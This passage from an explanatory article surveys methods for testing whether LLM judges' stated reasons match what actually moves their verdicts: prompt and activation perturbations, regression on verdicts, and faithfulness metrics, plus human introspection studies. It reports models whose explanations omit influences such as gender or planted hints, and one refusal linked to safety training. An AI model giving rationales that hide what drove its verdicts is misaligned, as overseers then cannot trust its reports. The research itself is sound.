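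The judge gave the expected verdicts in only 186 of 493 valid pairs (37.7%). It passed both responses in 107 pairs, failed both in 112, and passed only the response that was meant to fail in the other 88. Overall, it passed 59.4% of the responses written to meet the criterion and 39.6% of those written to violate it, so by the formula above, meeting the criterion had an effect of about 20 percentage points. A judge that passed responses at random at those two rates would have given the expected verdicts in 35.9% of pairs. The judge's verdicts therefore look very noisy, with a slight tendency to favour responses that meet the criterion.

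The responses may explain part of the inconsistency. Mistral-7B wrote each one from scratch, so the two responses in a pair differed in more than the criterion. Although the researchers inspected the pairs by hand, some responses may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. The researchers also ran the models at a temperature of 1.0 and reported no reruns to show how much of the inconsistency was noise. Results from a 7-billion-parameter judge are also a poor guide to how the best current models would do.

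In a second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the response and reversed the criterion. The judge's verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for responses by the model Gemma and 32.2% for responses by LLaMA. The judge failed the Gemma responses under both the original and the reversed criterion in 82.4% of cases, although a response should normally meet one or the other. It seems to have been biased toward failing these responses whatever the rubric required.

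A separate classifier that saw only the rubric text could also predict the judge's verdicts, with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and a classifier can learn which ones, so this result alone doesn't show that the judge ignored the responses.

### Changing the scoring instructions

Some of the features that move a score are in the grading prompt rather than the answer. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five judges score the same answers on a five-point scale while they altered the prompt. In one test, they listed the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5. This changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the dataset, and 32% to 46% of the scores from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Replacing the numbers with the letters E to A changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores.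 Most of these changes were small, and GPT-4o's scores moved by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average.

The researchers set the temperature to zero but did not report rerunning the original prompt, so some of these changes are noise. The share of noise is probably small, because Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature zero.

A changed score isn't necessarily worse. When the scores were listed in descending order, GPT-4o agreed slightly better with people on both datasets that included human scores. When Li and colleagues showed the judges a sample answer worth full marks, 35% to 49% of the scores changed, but this prompt gave some of the closest agreement with human scores. The flip rate shows that the instructions matter, but choosing which version to use requires a comparison with human scores.

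These results show that the usual questions about what a grader values in an answer can't uncover an effect that comes from the rubric's layout.

### Changing a judge's internal activations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also test a feature without editing the text. Xu and colleagues gave judges answers to 4,500 questions, with and without cues such as a bad rating from earlier reviewers. In open models, they selected cases where a cue had clearly changed the score and compared the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) with and without the cue. The difference gave them a typical activation pattern for each cue.

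They then added the pattern for a damaging cue to the judge's activations while it read an answer without the cue, and the score fell as if the cue were there. When they subtracted the pattern while the judge read an answer with the cue, the score returned almost to normal. A random pattern of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. The pattern for a different cue had less effect than the correct one but several times more than a random one, so the cues seem to share part of a mechanism.

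This is good evidence that the pattern can produce a biased score. It doesn't show that the cue normally works only through that pattern, and the researchers don't claim it does. The method also begins with ordinary perturbations, because finding a cue's pattern requires examples with and without the cue.

### What these tests can miss

A perturbation tests only a feature that someone already suspects, and those suspicions are often wrong. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) asked GPT-4o to compare pairs of responses and suggest why a reward model had scored one higher. The researchers then added each suggested feature to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Only 35% to 38% of the suggestions changed the score in the expected direction in both tests. Smaller models trained on the results of such tests did somewhat better, at 38% to 48%. Many features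 taken from a grader's own replies would probably fail as well.

Features can also interact. When either of two flaws is enough to fail an answer, correcting them one at a time wrongly suggests that neither matters. Testing all four combinations of the two flaws would show that both do. But ten features would require 1,024 versions of every answer, so when there are many features, estimating their weights from verdicts on many varied answers is more practical.

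A small average effect can hide larger effects in opposite directions. When Xu and colleagues added an academic-style citation to answers, Llama-3.1-8B's scores rose by 0.21 points out of 10 on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, and fell by 0.16 on SocialMaze, a test of social reasoning. The average change over nine benchmarks was only 0.02, so citations would appear to make no difference. Measuring the effect separately for each kind of answer solves this problem but requires more data. Even with 500 questions per benchmark, the researchers warn against interpreting differences below 0.15.

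Finally, a grader may react to an artificial cue because it looks like a test or an attempt at manipulation. The note "92% of reviewers found this helpful" lowered the scores Llama-3.1-8B gave on all nine benchmarks, by 0.18 to 0.78 points. The experiment doesn't show why, but the note may have looked suspicious. If so, the result would reveal little about how the grader treats popularity in ordinary use. Testers can reduce this risk by using cues that already occur in the grader's normal inputs and checking whether less conspicuous versions have the same effect.

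## Estimating a grader's weights from many verdicts

A tester can also look for operative criteria without editing any answers. A grader in regular use gives thousands of verdicts on pairs of answers that already differ in length, accuracy, tone and other features. The tester records the differences within each pair, then finds the weights that best predict the grader's choices. One collection of verdicts can give estimates for dozens of features, whereas perturbation requires a new set of edits for each.

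### Fitting a regression to the verdicts

The usual tool is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

Pr(grader picks A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each d is 1 if answer A has more of a given attribute, −1 if B has more, and 0 if there is no clear difference. Each w is the weight of that attribute, and b is any general lean toward A. A program searches for the weights that best fit the grader's choices.

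In the French Revolution example, A had both the better structure and fewer errors, so that verdict can't show which of the two mattered. To find out, one could collect the grader's verdicts on many pairs in which one answer has the better structure and the other has fewer errors.

When researchers fitted such a model to the choices of Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, the weight for instruction adherence was 0.52. This means that if A follows the instructions better than B, the odds that Gemma picks A are about 1.7 times (e to the power 0.52) what they would be if both followed them equally well. In an otherwise even pair, that raises A's chance from 50% to 63%. The weight for a correct final answer was 0.33, which would raise A's chance from 50% to 58%.

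Noisier verdicts shrink all of a grader's estimated weights, so the ratios between weights are more informative than their raw sizes. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) had language models choose between ways of running a simulated emergency department, and used the ratio of two fitted coefficients to compare criteria. For Gemma, instruction adherence counted about 1.6 times as much as correctness.

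### Twenty-one judges and 87 attributes

The Gemma figures come from *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and had 21 judges pick the better response in each pair. In separate requests, each judge compared the two responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, empathy, factual accuracy and verbosity. The judges answered every attribute question twice, once with the responses in each order, which took 182.7 million requests. The researchers kept an answer only if the judge chose the same response both times.

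Two small Qwen models chose the second response about 80% of the time in these comparisons, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis of weights. For the other 19 judges, the fitted weights predicted about 82% of choices on pairs not used in the regression, ranging from 72% for a small DeepSeek model to 87% for Gemma-4-31B. The other 18% could reflect criteria missing from the regression, position bias or random variation. The researchers collected each overall choice only once, in one order, so they can't separate these explanations with their data.

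Each judge's weights were similar when fitted separately to two halves of the pairs, with a correlation of 0.911 to 0.986 after a standard correction for the smaller samples. The mean correlation between different judges was only 0.609. Estimation error explains little of this difference, because simulated judges with identical weights still had a mean correlation of 0.944.

Judges could also get different weights because they perceive the responses differently. The researchers therefore refitted every judge's choices using the majority's view of each attribute. The mean correlation between judges was still only 0.575, and the predictions were almost as accurate as before. After refitting, all 19 judges had positive weights for correctness, but Gemma-3-27B's weight for empathy was larger than its weight for correctness, and Mistral-Small-24B's largest weight was for formatting.

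Judges can agree about the qualities of two responses and still disagree about which is better, as they did with one pair about home workouts. Response A recommended consulting a doctor and a trainer, while response B listed exercises. Eight judges chose A and eleven chose B. All 19 found B more specific, and the 18 that answered consistently on insight all found A more insightful. A rationale that praised B for being specific would therefore have been true, even according to the judges that chose A, but it would not have shown how much specificity counted toward the verdict.

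Across the whole collection, judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that both answered consistently, which were about 22% of the total. Agreement was 69.5% when the researchers used a single answer to each question.

Cao and colleagues never asked the judges which attributes they weighted most heavily, so the study provides operative weights but no stated weights to compare them with.

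### Naming a criterion does not set its weight

Developers often try to control a grader's priorities by listing criteria in a rubric. Cao and colleagues tested how well this works on four graders. For each dataset, they fitted target weights that best predicted its existing labels, which came from people, AI models or benchmarks. They then put the six attributes with the largest weights into the grader's prompt as a rubric. Finally, they estimated the grader's weights from its new verdicts and measured how similar these were to the target weights, with 100 meaning identical proportions.

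With the rubric, Qwen3.5-4B's agreement with the labels rose from 63.8% to 66.8%, but the similarity of its weights to the ones behind the rubric fell from 58.9 to 54.2. For the other three judges, the similarity rose by 2.0, 13.8 and 20.3 points. The researchers did not report repeated runs, so the smaller changes could be noise. A rubric can evidently shift a grader's weights, but its author can't assume that they will match the intended ones.

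One reason is that a list of criteria doesn't settle which answer is better when the criteria conflict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to get to campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. Each meets a different two of the rubric's four criteria. If A's two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and B's have 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin, and the rubric allows either result.

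The researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model, 200 pairs with conflicts of this kind, each in both orders. When the prompt didn't say how to make trade-offs, the model picked a winner in 176 of the 400 cases. In 119 of those, it gave no premise for putting one criterion ahead of another. The model never picked a winner under a rule that the winner couldn't be worse on any criterion, but the output format also differed between the two conditions.

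In another test, Pan and colleagues gave six open models the exact result for each criterion, so the models didn't have to assess any text. The prompt told them not to choose a winner when criteria conflicted and banned majority voting. They still chose a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. In 577 cases, a model chose the same answer in both orders of presentation, and that answer was always the one that won on more criteria, as the banned majority vote would have chosen. In a follow-up, three models that reasoned before answering committed only 2 such violations in 9,720 judgements.

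A developer can avoid the problem by having a program weight the attributes instead of the judge. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons but had a program combine them using weights fitted to each dataset's labels. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Without one dataset whose labels consistently favoured plainer responses, the gain was 4.0 points instead of 5.5. The weights in this method are known, but the judge can still get the attribute comparisons wrong.

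### Do verdicts follow a judge's own scores?

Regression can also test whether a verdict follows from the scores a judge has just written down. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* for Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. They prompted the judge to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, consider how much each criterion should count for the question, and then give an overall verdict on a five-point scale.

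They predicted the overall verdict o from the five criterion scores f:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²

Here ε is the part of the verdict that the scores don't explain, ô is the predicted verdict and ō is the average verdict. R² is 1 if the scores fully determine the verdict and 0 if they don't help predict it. The researchers also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, to allow for curves and interactions. They called the higher of the two R² values "schematic adherence", and the unexplained share is 1 minus that value.

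| Judge | Unexplained share of the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The last row shows that DeepSeek-R1-32B's five criterion scores predict its verdicts poorly, but the measure probably exaggerates the problem. The prompt told judges to weight the criteria differently for different questions, while the regression used one set of weights for all of them. The regression would therefore leave some verdicts unexplained even for a judge that followed the instructions perfectly.

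Formatting errors probably contributed too. In the runs without reasoning, the researchers' program failed to extract about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores and recorded them as ties. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 0.06%. All four judges are also well behind current models.

When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into a ranking of models, the criterion scores explained 99.8% of the variation. A ranking combines hundreds of verdicts per model, so much of the variation specific to individual verdicts cancels out. A leaderboard can therefore appear to follow its rubric almost exactly even when the individual verdicts don't. Deciding whether to believe a single rationale requires the result for individual verdicts.

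### What fitted weights can hide

Regression is unreliable at dividing credit between attributes that occur together. If the more detailed answer is always the longer one, weights of 0.4 for detail and 0 for length predict the same choices as 0 and 0.4, or 0.2 each. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), which fits a regression to models' choices between names and between numbers, warns that weight may move from one feature to another closely correlated with it. On Arena-Hard Auto, most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93.

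The same problem affects the weights in JudgeProfile. Depth had the smallest average weight of all 87 attributes, while completeness was well above average. The judges may not care about depth, or the fit may have assigned its effect to completeness and similar attributes. When Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 79.9%. Since quite different weights can predict nearly the same choices, a gap between a grader's stated and fitted weights is weak evidence that the grader is wrong about its own weights. Testers can get firmer estimates by combining overlapping attributes, or by collecting pairs in which those attributes differ, for example by including short answers with a lot of detail.

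An attribute missing from the list gets no weight, and its influence may be attributed to a listed one. If a grader favours answers that cite sources, and the list includes accuracy but not citations, the weight for accuracy may be too high. The position of an answer can also distort the weights, so the emergency department study included a term for presentation order and compared its predictions with those based on order alone.

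The attribute ratings usually come from a language model too, and its overall judgment of a text may affect them, just as a person who likes an essay rates everything about it more highly. Psychologists call this a halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, judges' scores for different traits of an essay still had an average correlation of 0.26 (0.15 to 0.49 across judges) after the researchers controlled for the essay's overall quality.

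The data in JudgeProfile are consistent with a halo effect. Judges that picked the same winner agreed 92% of the time about which response had the more correct final answer, while judges that picked different winners agreed only 66% of the time. For level of detail, which is less a matter of merit, the figures were 94% and 93%. The judges may have picked different winners because they disagreed about correctness, or each may have judged correctness in favour of the response it already preferred. The regression would give correctness a large weight in either case. Using ratings from people or other models reduces the risk of mistaking the second case for the first.

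A weighted sum may also misdescribe how a grader decides. Suppose a grader's overall score is the lower of its accuracy and clarity scores, and nearly all the answers it sees are accurate. A regression would give almost all the weight to clarity, although an inaccurate answer would fail just as surely as an unclear one. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that when the true rule isn't linear and the data are unbalanced, a linear model can even rank two criteria in the wrong order of importance. Their alternative mainly assumes that a better score on a criterion never lowers the overall score. On hotel reviews, it cut the avoidable part of the prediction error by up to 69%, but the reviews were so noisy that overall predictions improved only modestly.

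The number of verdicts also matters. When Cao and colleagues fitted all 87 weights to each dataset separately, with 617 to 4,481 pairs per dataset, the split-half correlations ranged from only 0.19 to 0.78. A tester with a few hundred verdicts should estimate weights for at most a handful of attributes.

Cao and colleagues point out that even accurate weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. A judge with a large weight for empathy may never compute anything that corresponds to empathy. A large weight also doesn't show that changing the attribute would change the verdict, because an attribute can predict verdicts without causing them, as with length and style in the version-shift study. The attributes with the largest weights are therefore the ones to test next by perturbation.

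## Measuring the match between what a grader says and what moves it

Once a tester has a grader's stated criteria and an estimate of its operative ones, the remaining step is to compare them. Researchers have four main ways of doing this, which answer different questions:

- How often do rationales mention a cue that changed the verdict?
- How closely do the weights a grader reports match its measured weights?
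- How much does an explanation help a reader predict verdicts on changed inputs?
- How often does acting on the stated reason change the verdict?

### Acknowledgement rate

The acknowledgement rate is the share of rationales that mention a cue, and it depends heavily on which rationales the tester counts. In an invented example, a grader compares 200 pairs of answers, each with one answer labelled "expert" and the other "novice". When the tester swaps the labels, 60 verdicts change. When the tester reruns the pairs unchanged, 20 change. Of the 60 rationales for verdicts that changed after the swap, 6 mention the label.

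The grader mentioned the label in 6 of the 60 changed verdicts, an acknowledgement rate of 10%. But the reruns suggest that about 20 of those verdicts would have changed anyway, so they involved no influence to acknowledge. If all six mentions belong to the roughly 40 changes the label caused, the rate is 15%. A single run can't show which changes those are, so a careful tester would run each pair several times with each labelling.

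Marioriyad and colleagues average over all rationales, including those for verdicts that the label didn't change. In the invented example, this method would give 3% if none of the other 140 rationales mentioned the label. The same grader could therefore have a published rate of 3%, 10% or 15%.

The rate also depends on what counts as a mention. *The Silent Judge* requires the rationale to give the cue as a reason for the verdict, which is stricter than a passing reference. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) measured this effect in 10,276 cases where open models had changed their answers to follow a misleading hint. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of three language models to check the remaining cases raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served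 as a reason, produced a rate of 69.7%. For hints that exploited the models' tendency to agree with people, the rate was 97.3% by the panel method and 53.9% by Claude's. One model ranked first of twelve by the panel method and seventh by Claude's.

A further problem is that the measure rewards explanations that mention everything. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, point out that a model could get a perfect score by repeating its entire input. They therefore also count mentions of details that made no difference, and calculate the correlation between influence and mention:

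φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here a is the number of cases in which the detail was influential and mentioned, b influential but not mentioned, c mentioned but not influential, and d neither. φ counts as zero when the grader always or never mentions the detail. In the label example, φ is 0.27 if none of the 140 rationales for unchanged verdicts mention the label. If 14 of them do, φ is 0, because the grader mentions the label 10% of the time whether or not the verdict changed.

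This correlation has its own weakness because it depends on how common influential details are. A model that mentions 50% of influential details and 10% of the others would score 0.44 if half of the details are influential, but only 0.27 if one in twenty is. It is safer to report both mention rates alongside the correlation.

A grader's stated reasons can be true even when its acknowledgement rate is low. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many explanations are merely incomplete, because a short text can't list everything that affected an answer. They sampled many explanations for answers that had followed a hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 explanations. When the hint was hidden in metadata or in the formatting of examples, sampling more explanations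 made little difference.

A 13% chance of a mention on each attempt would be enough to produce the 90% figure. At that rate, someone who reads a single rationale would usually see no mention of the hint. But the result gives testers a reason to ask several times before concluding that a grader can't name a cue.

### Correlation between reported and measured weights

If a grader reports numerical weights, a tester can compare them with how much edits change its scores. For example, a grader might divide 100 points among four features. The tester would then make one kind of edit for each feature and measure how much the grader's score changes on a ten-point scale.

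| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported weight | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Change in score | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Share of total change | 38% | 23% | 8% | 31% |

The correlation between the reported weights and the shares is about 0.50. With only four features, that is weak evidence of a match, because two unrelated sets of four numbers would correlate at least this well roughly a quarter of the time.

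The grader described the relative importance of accuracy, completeness and clarity almost perfectly but badly understated the importance of length. If the tester had left length off the list, the correlation would have been nearly 1. A high correlation therefore gives no information about features the tester didn't think to list.

The size of each edit also matters. Suppose the length edit doubled the answer's length, and the effect on the score is proportional to the amount added. An edit that added only a quarter of the original length would have moved the score by 0.2 instead of 0.8. The shares would then be 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, and the correlation would be 0.98, even though the grader was the same.

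Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, found a large effect of this kind when they had models rate the risk of prompts from 1 to 5. Replacing the risk that a model had ranked first changed the rating 71% of the time when the replacement was a different kind of risk, and 31% of the time when it was another example of the same risk. A tester can make effects comparable by basing the size of each edit on how much the feature normally varies between the answers the grader sees.

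Correlation also ignores scale. Reported weights of 28, 24, 24 and 24 correlate perfectly with effect shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, even though the weights make the dominant feature look barely more important than the rest. The tester should look at the gap between each reported weight and its effect share as well as the correlation.

### Comparing concepts in ordinary explanations

Most rationales contain no weights, but a tester can count how often they mention each feature. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) use an example about hiring a nurse to introduce their method for doing this. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man, described as intelligent and compassionate, and a 26-year-old woman, described as enjoying helping people and being good at solving problems. Across 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited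 traits or skills in 85% of cases, age in 62% and gender in none.

The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. The model now chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations still never mentioned gender. One explanation from before the swap cited the younger candidate's problem-solving skills, and one from after it cited the older candidate's experience. Each reason is plausible by itself, and only the comparison shows that gender accounted for much of the difference.

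Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers for each concept, such as the candidates' ages or genders. The causal effect is how much the model's answers change when the concept changes:

CE(x, C) = average over new values c′ of D(P(Y | x with c′) ‖ P(Y | x))

Here x is the original question, C the concept, Y the model's answer, and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations, across the original and edited questions, that present the concept as having affected the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the causal effect and the explanation-implied effect across the concepts in a question. In the nursing example, the gender swap has a causal effect of about 0.42 (using natural logarithms) and an explanation-implied effect of 0.

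The study tested three models, all now old, on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 medical exam questions. GPT-4o identified the concepts and wrote the edited questions. Faithfulness scores for the bias questions were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. For the medical questions they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The margins of error were wide because there were so few questions. For example, the 90% interval for GPT-3.5's score on the bias questions ran from 0.42 to 1.00.

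A model's explanations can get a good faithfulness score even when they rarely mention something that had a large effect on its answers. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was generally incompetent. For GPT-3.5, the men's tasks had an effect of 0.37 and their wealth had an effect of 0.28. The explanations always cited the tasks but cited wealth only 2% of the time. The faithfulness score for this question was still 0.72, because the model mentioned the most influential concept and seldom mentioned the least influential one.

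The individual numbers also show what kind of influence the explanations leave out. GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose between the two men, saying the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. The question was still just as ambiguous, so the mention of wealth must have contributed to the refusal. Matton and colleagues think this may come from safety training that discourages potentially harmful answers.

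The method also measures the size of an effect but not its direction, so a judge could still look faithful if its explanations said it rewarded brevity while its scores rewarded length. And it changes one concept at a time, which works poorly when concepts are correlated.

A tester can make a similar comparison for a single verdict with fitted weights. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They fitted a logistic regression to the choices, then multiplied each weight by the difference between the two options to find which attribute contributed most to a choice. The regression correctly predicted 80% of new choices, but its top attribute matched the one the model named as most important only 61% of the time. Some of these mismatches may be errors in the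 regression, which got a fifth of the new choices wrong. The models also had only four attributes to choose from, whereas a grader explaining its opinion of an essay can name anything.

### Helping a reader predict other verdicts

An explanation should also help people predict the grader's verdicts on other inputs. One way to test this is to show a reader the grader's verdict on one input and ask the reader to predict its verdict on a slightly different one, first without the explanation and then with it. The reader can be a person or another language model.

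*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), an early study of this approach, measured how often readers correctly inferred a model's answers from its explanations, and how varied the inputs were for which an explanation let them do so. The second measure helps identify explanations that apply only to near-copies of the original input.

Accuracy with the explanation isn't enough, because readers often guess correctly without one. If an edit is small, for example, assuming that the verdict stays the same will usually work. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation provides:

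gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers correctly predict 70% of verdicts without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 0.30. A negative gain means the explanation misled them.

The result depends on the inputs for which the reader has to predict the model's answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues criticise changing one concept at a time because it can't show whether an explanation captures how concepts interact. They also found that Matton and colleagues' method produced medically inconsistent patients when applied to breast cancer cases, so they used real cases that differed from the original in at most two features. Inputs that differ too much from the original cause another problem. Suppose a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs more. That explanation doesn't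 cover dollar bills, so it doesn't give a reader enough information to predict the model's answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill.

Language models are convenient readers of explanations, but they may ignore the explanation and solve the task themselves. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, using test sets in which the classifier was wrong half the time. On several datasets, the models correctly predicted over 70% of outputs without any examples or explanations. On film reviews, they gave the correct classification almost every time, whatever explanation they received, even though the task was to predict the classifier's output when it was wrong as well as when it was right.

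The researchers recommend including more cases where the model being explained is wrong. For a grader, these would be pairs of answers where it disagrees with people. A reader with good judgement can't predict those verdicts just by picking the better answer.

Even a real gain doesn't prove that the stated reason produced the verdict. If a grader rewards length but its explanation cites detail, the explanation will still help readers predict verdicts as long as the longer answers are also the more detailed ones. The mistake may not matter much to someone forecasting verdicts on ordinary answers, but it matters to someone trying to improve an answer by adding detail.

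### Acting on the stated reason

The most practical test is to change what the explanation cites and see whether the verdict changes. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* applies this test to explanations of denied requests. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to bar them. Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the family's assets were too high, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would still be denied because of the home.

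The study covers 141,750 explanations by 20 language models of decisions made under seven sets of rules. An explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites, other than to the request itself, would reverse the decision. Because the rules were written as a program, the researcher could check this exactly. Under six of the seven sets of rules, when a denial had two or more separate reasons, correcting just one almost never reversed it. Citing a true reason therefore predicted whether an explanation would pass no better than chance (AUROC 0.49).

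Frontier models' explanations of these denials passed 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest open models. When a denial had four or more separate reasons, even most of the reasoning and frontier models passed less than 80% of the time. For the 14 open models that had started below 90%, asking for every rule behind the denial raised the pass rate by 14 to 61 percentage points.

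This test rewards explanations that cite every fact, since being free to change all the changeable facts is enough to reverse any reversible decision. The study therefore also reports the share of cited facts that belonged to a real reason. The test is also lenient because it accepts any change to the cited facts that reverses the decision, even one the explanation never suggests. When three open models had to tell people exactly what to change, 25% to 34% of their explanations passed, but following the advice as written reversed the decision in only 17% to 21% of cases.

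In this study a program made the decisions and the language models only explained them, so the pass rates don't measure the models' self-knowledge. Kalyvas and colleagues came closer to measuring it by checking whether models' edits reversed the models' own classifications. A tester can do the same with a grader, using repeated runs and a placebo edit.

A failed test doesn't always mean the stated reason was false, as the housing case shows. Pawar and colleagues handle this by running two tests on each cited factor. A factor is necessary to the extent that changing it changes the verdict, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it while removing the other factors preserves the verdict. The family's assets would fail the first test and pass the second.

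The two tests can also give different results for the same explanations. In the risk-rating task, eight models each named the three risks that had most affected their rating. The correlation between their ranking and the measured effects was 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. In 26% of responses, the model left out a risk that was more necessary than one it had named, and in 9% it left out one that was more sufficient. These prompts contained only three or four risks, so a model could leave out at most one. When models recommended financial advisers based on 18 facts about a client, both rates were about 58%.

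### What to do with the result

Each feature has four possible results, which *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses to decide when to reward a model's explanation. To sort features by these results, the tester should choose a minimum effect in advance and count a feature as influential only if its effect exceeds both that minimum and the variation between reruns.

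| | Influential | Not influential |
|---|---|---|
| Named | The explanation is right about this feature. Check that the grader gives it about the right weight. If it is a cue, remove it from the input or correct for the bias. | Check whether the edit was too small or another reason was enough to decide the verdict. If neither explains the result, don't tell authors to work on this feature. |
| Not named | Ask again several times, in case the explanation was only incomplete. Don't rely on rationales to detect this feature; monitor it with edits, and hide it from the grader if it shouldn't count. | No action is needed for now. Test again if the grader, its prompt or the kind of answers it sees changes. |

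## How accurately people report the reasons for their own judgements

Psychologists compared people's stated reasons with the real influences on their judgements long before model graders existed. Their results provide a standard for graders, because the usual alternative to a model grader is a person, and people are often wrong about their own reasons too. They also developed a control that works just as well for graders, which is to check whether someone's explanation of their own judgement is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

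### Reasons that didn't match the causes

The best-known experiment appears in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Interviewers in a shop asked 52 people which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer".

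Nisbett and Wilson found this position effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers through the smell of the clothes. They suggest that shoppers may hold off choosing until they have seen everything, which would favour the last item. Many model judges also favour one position, so the stocking result is a close human parallel.

In another experiment, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warmly, and the other half saw him act rigid and distrustful towards his students. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their opinion of the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version reversed cause and effect, saying that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them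 like him less.

People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read versions that left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a physical description of the baby, or both. Removing these passages changed the average emotional impact by less than 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read the crib description said it had increased the impact.

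### Shared theories of what is plausible

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their judgements by considering what could plausibly have caused them, rather than by remembering how they reached them. The knit of a stocking sounds like a reason to prefer it, while its position on the table doesn't. Similarly, someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties. In their example, he may use private knowledge only to check quickly that his six worst enemies weren't there.

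These theories are often right, so people who rely on them can still report their reasons accurately. Nisbett and Wilson predict that a report will be accurate when the real influence is plausible and comes to mind easily, and few other plausible causes are available. For example, if a stranger hits someone and walks away, the victim will correctly explain why he dislikes the stranger.

Even when people correctly report the reason for a judgement, they may be guessing. Nisbett and Wilson cite a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Slightly less than a third eventually credited his hint. But Maier first gave some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited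 the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

### The observer control

If people's reasons come from shared theories, someone who never made the judgement should be able to give the same reasons. The Updike experiment showed some sign of this. Students who hadn't read the two passages predicted almost exactly the effects that those who had read them mistakenly reported.

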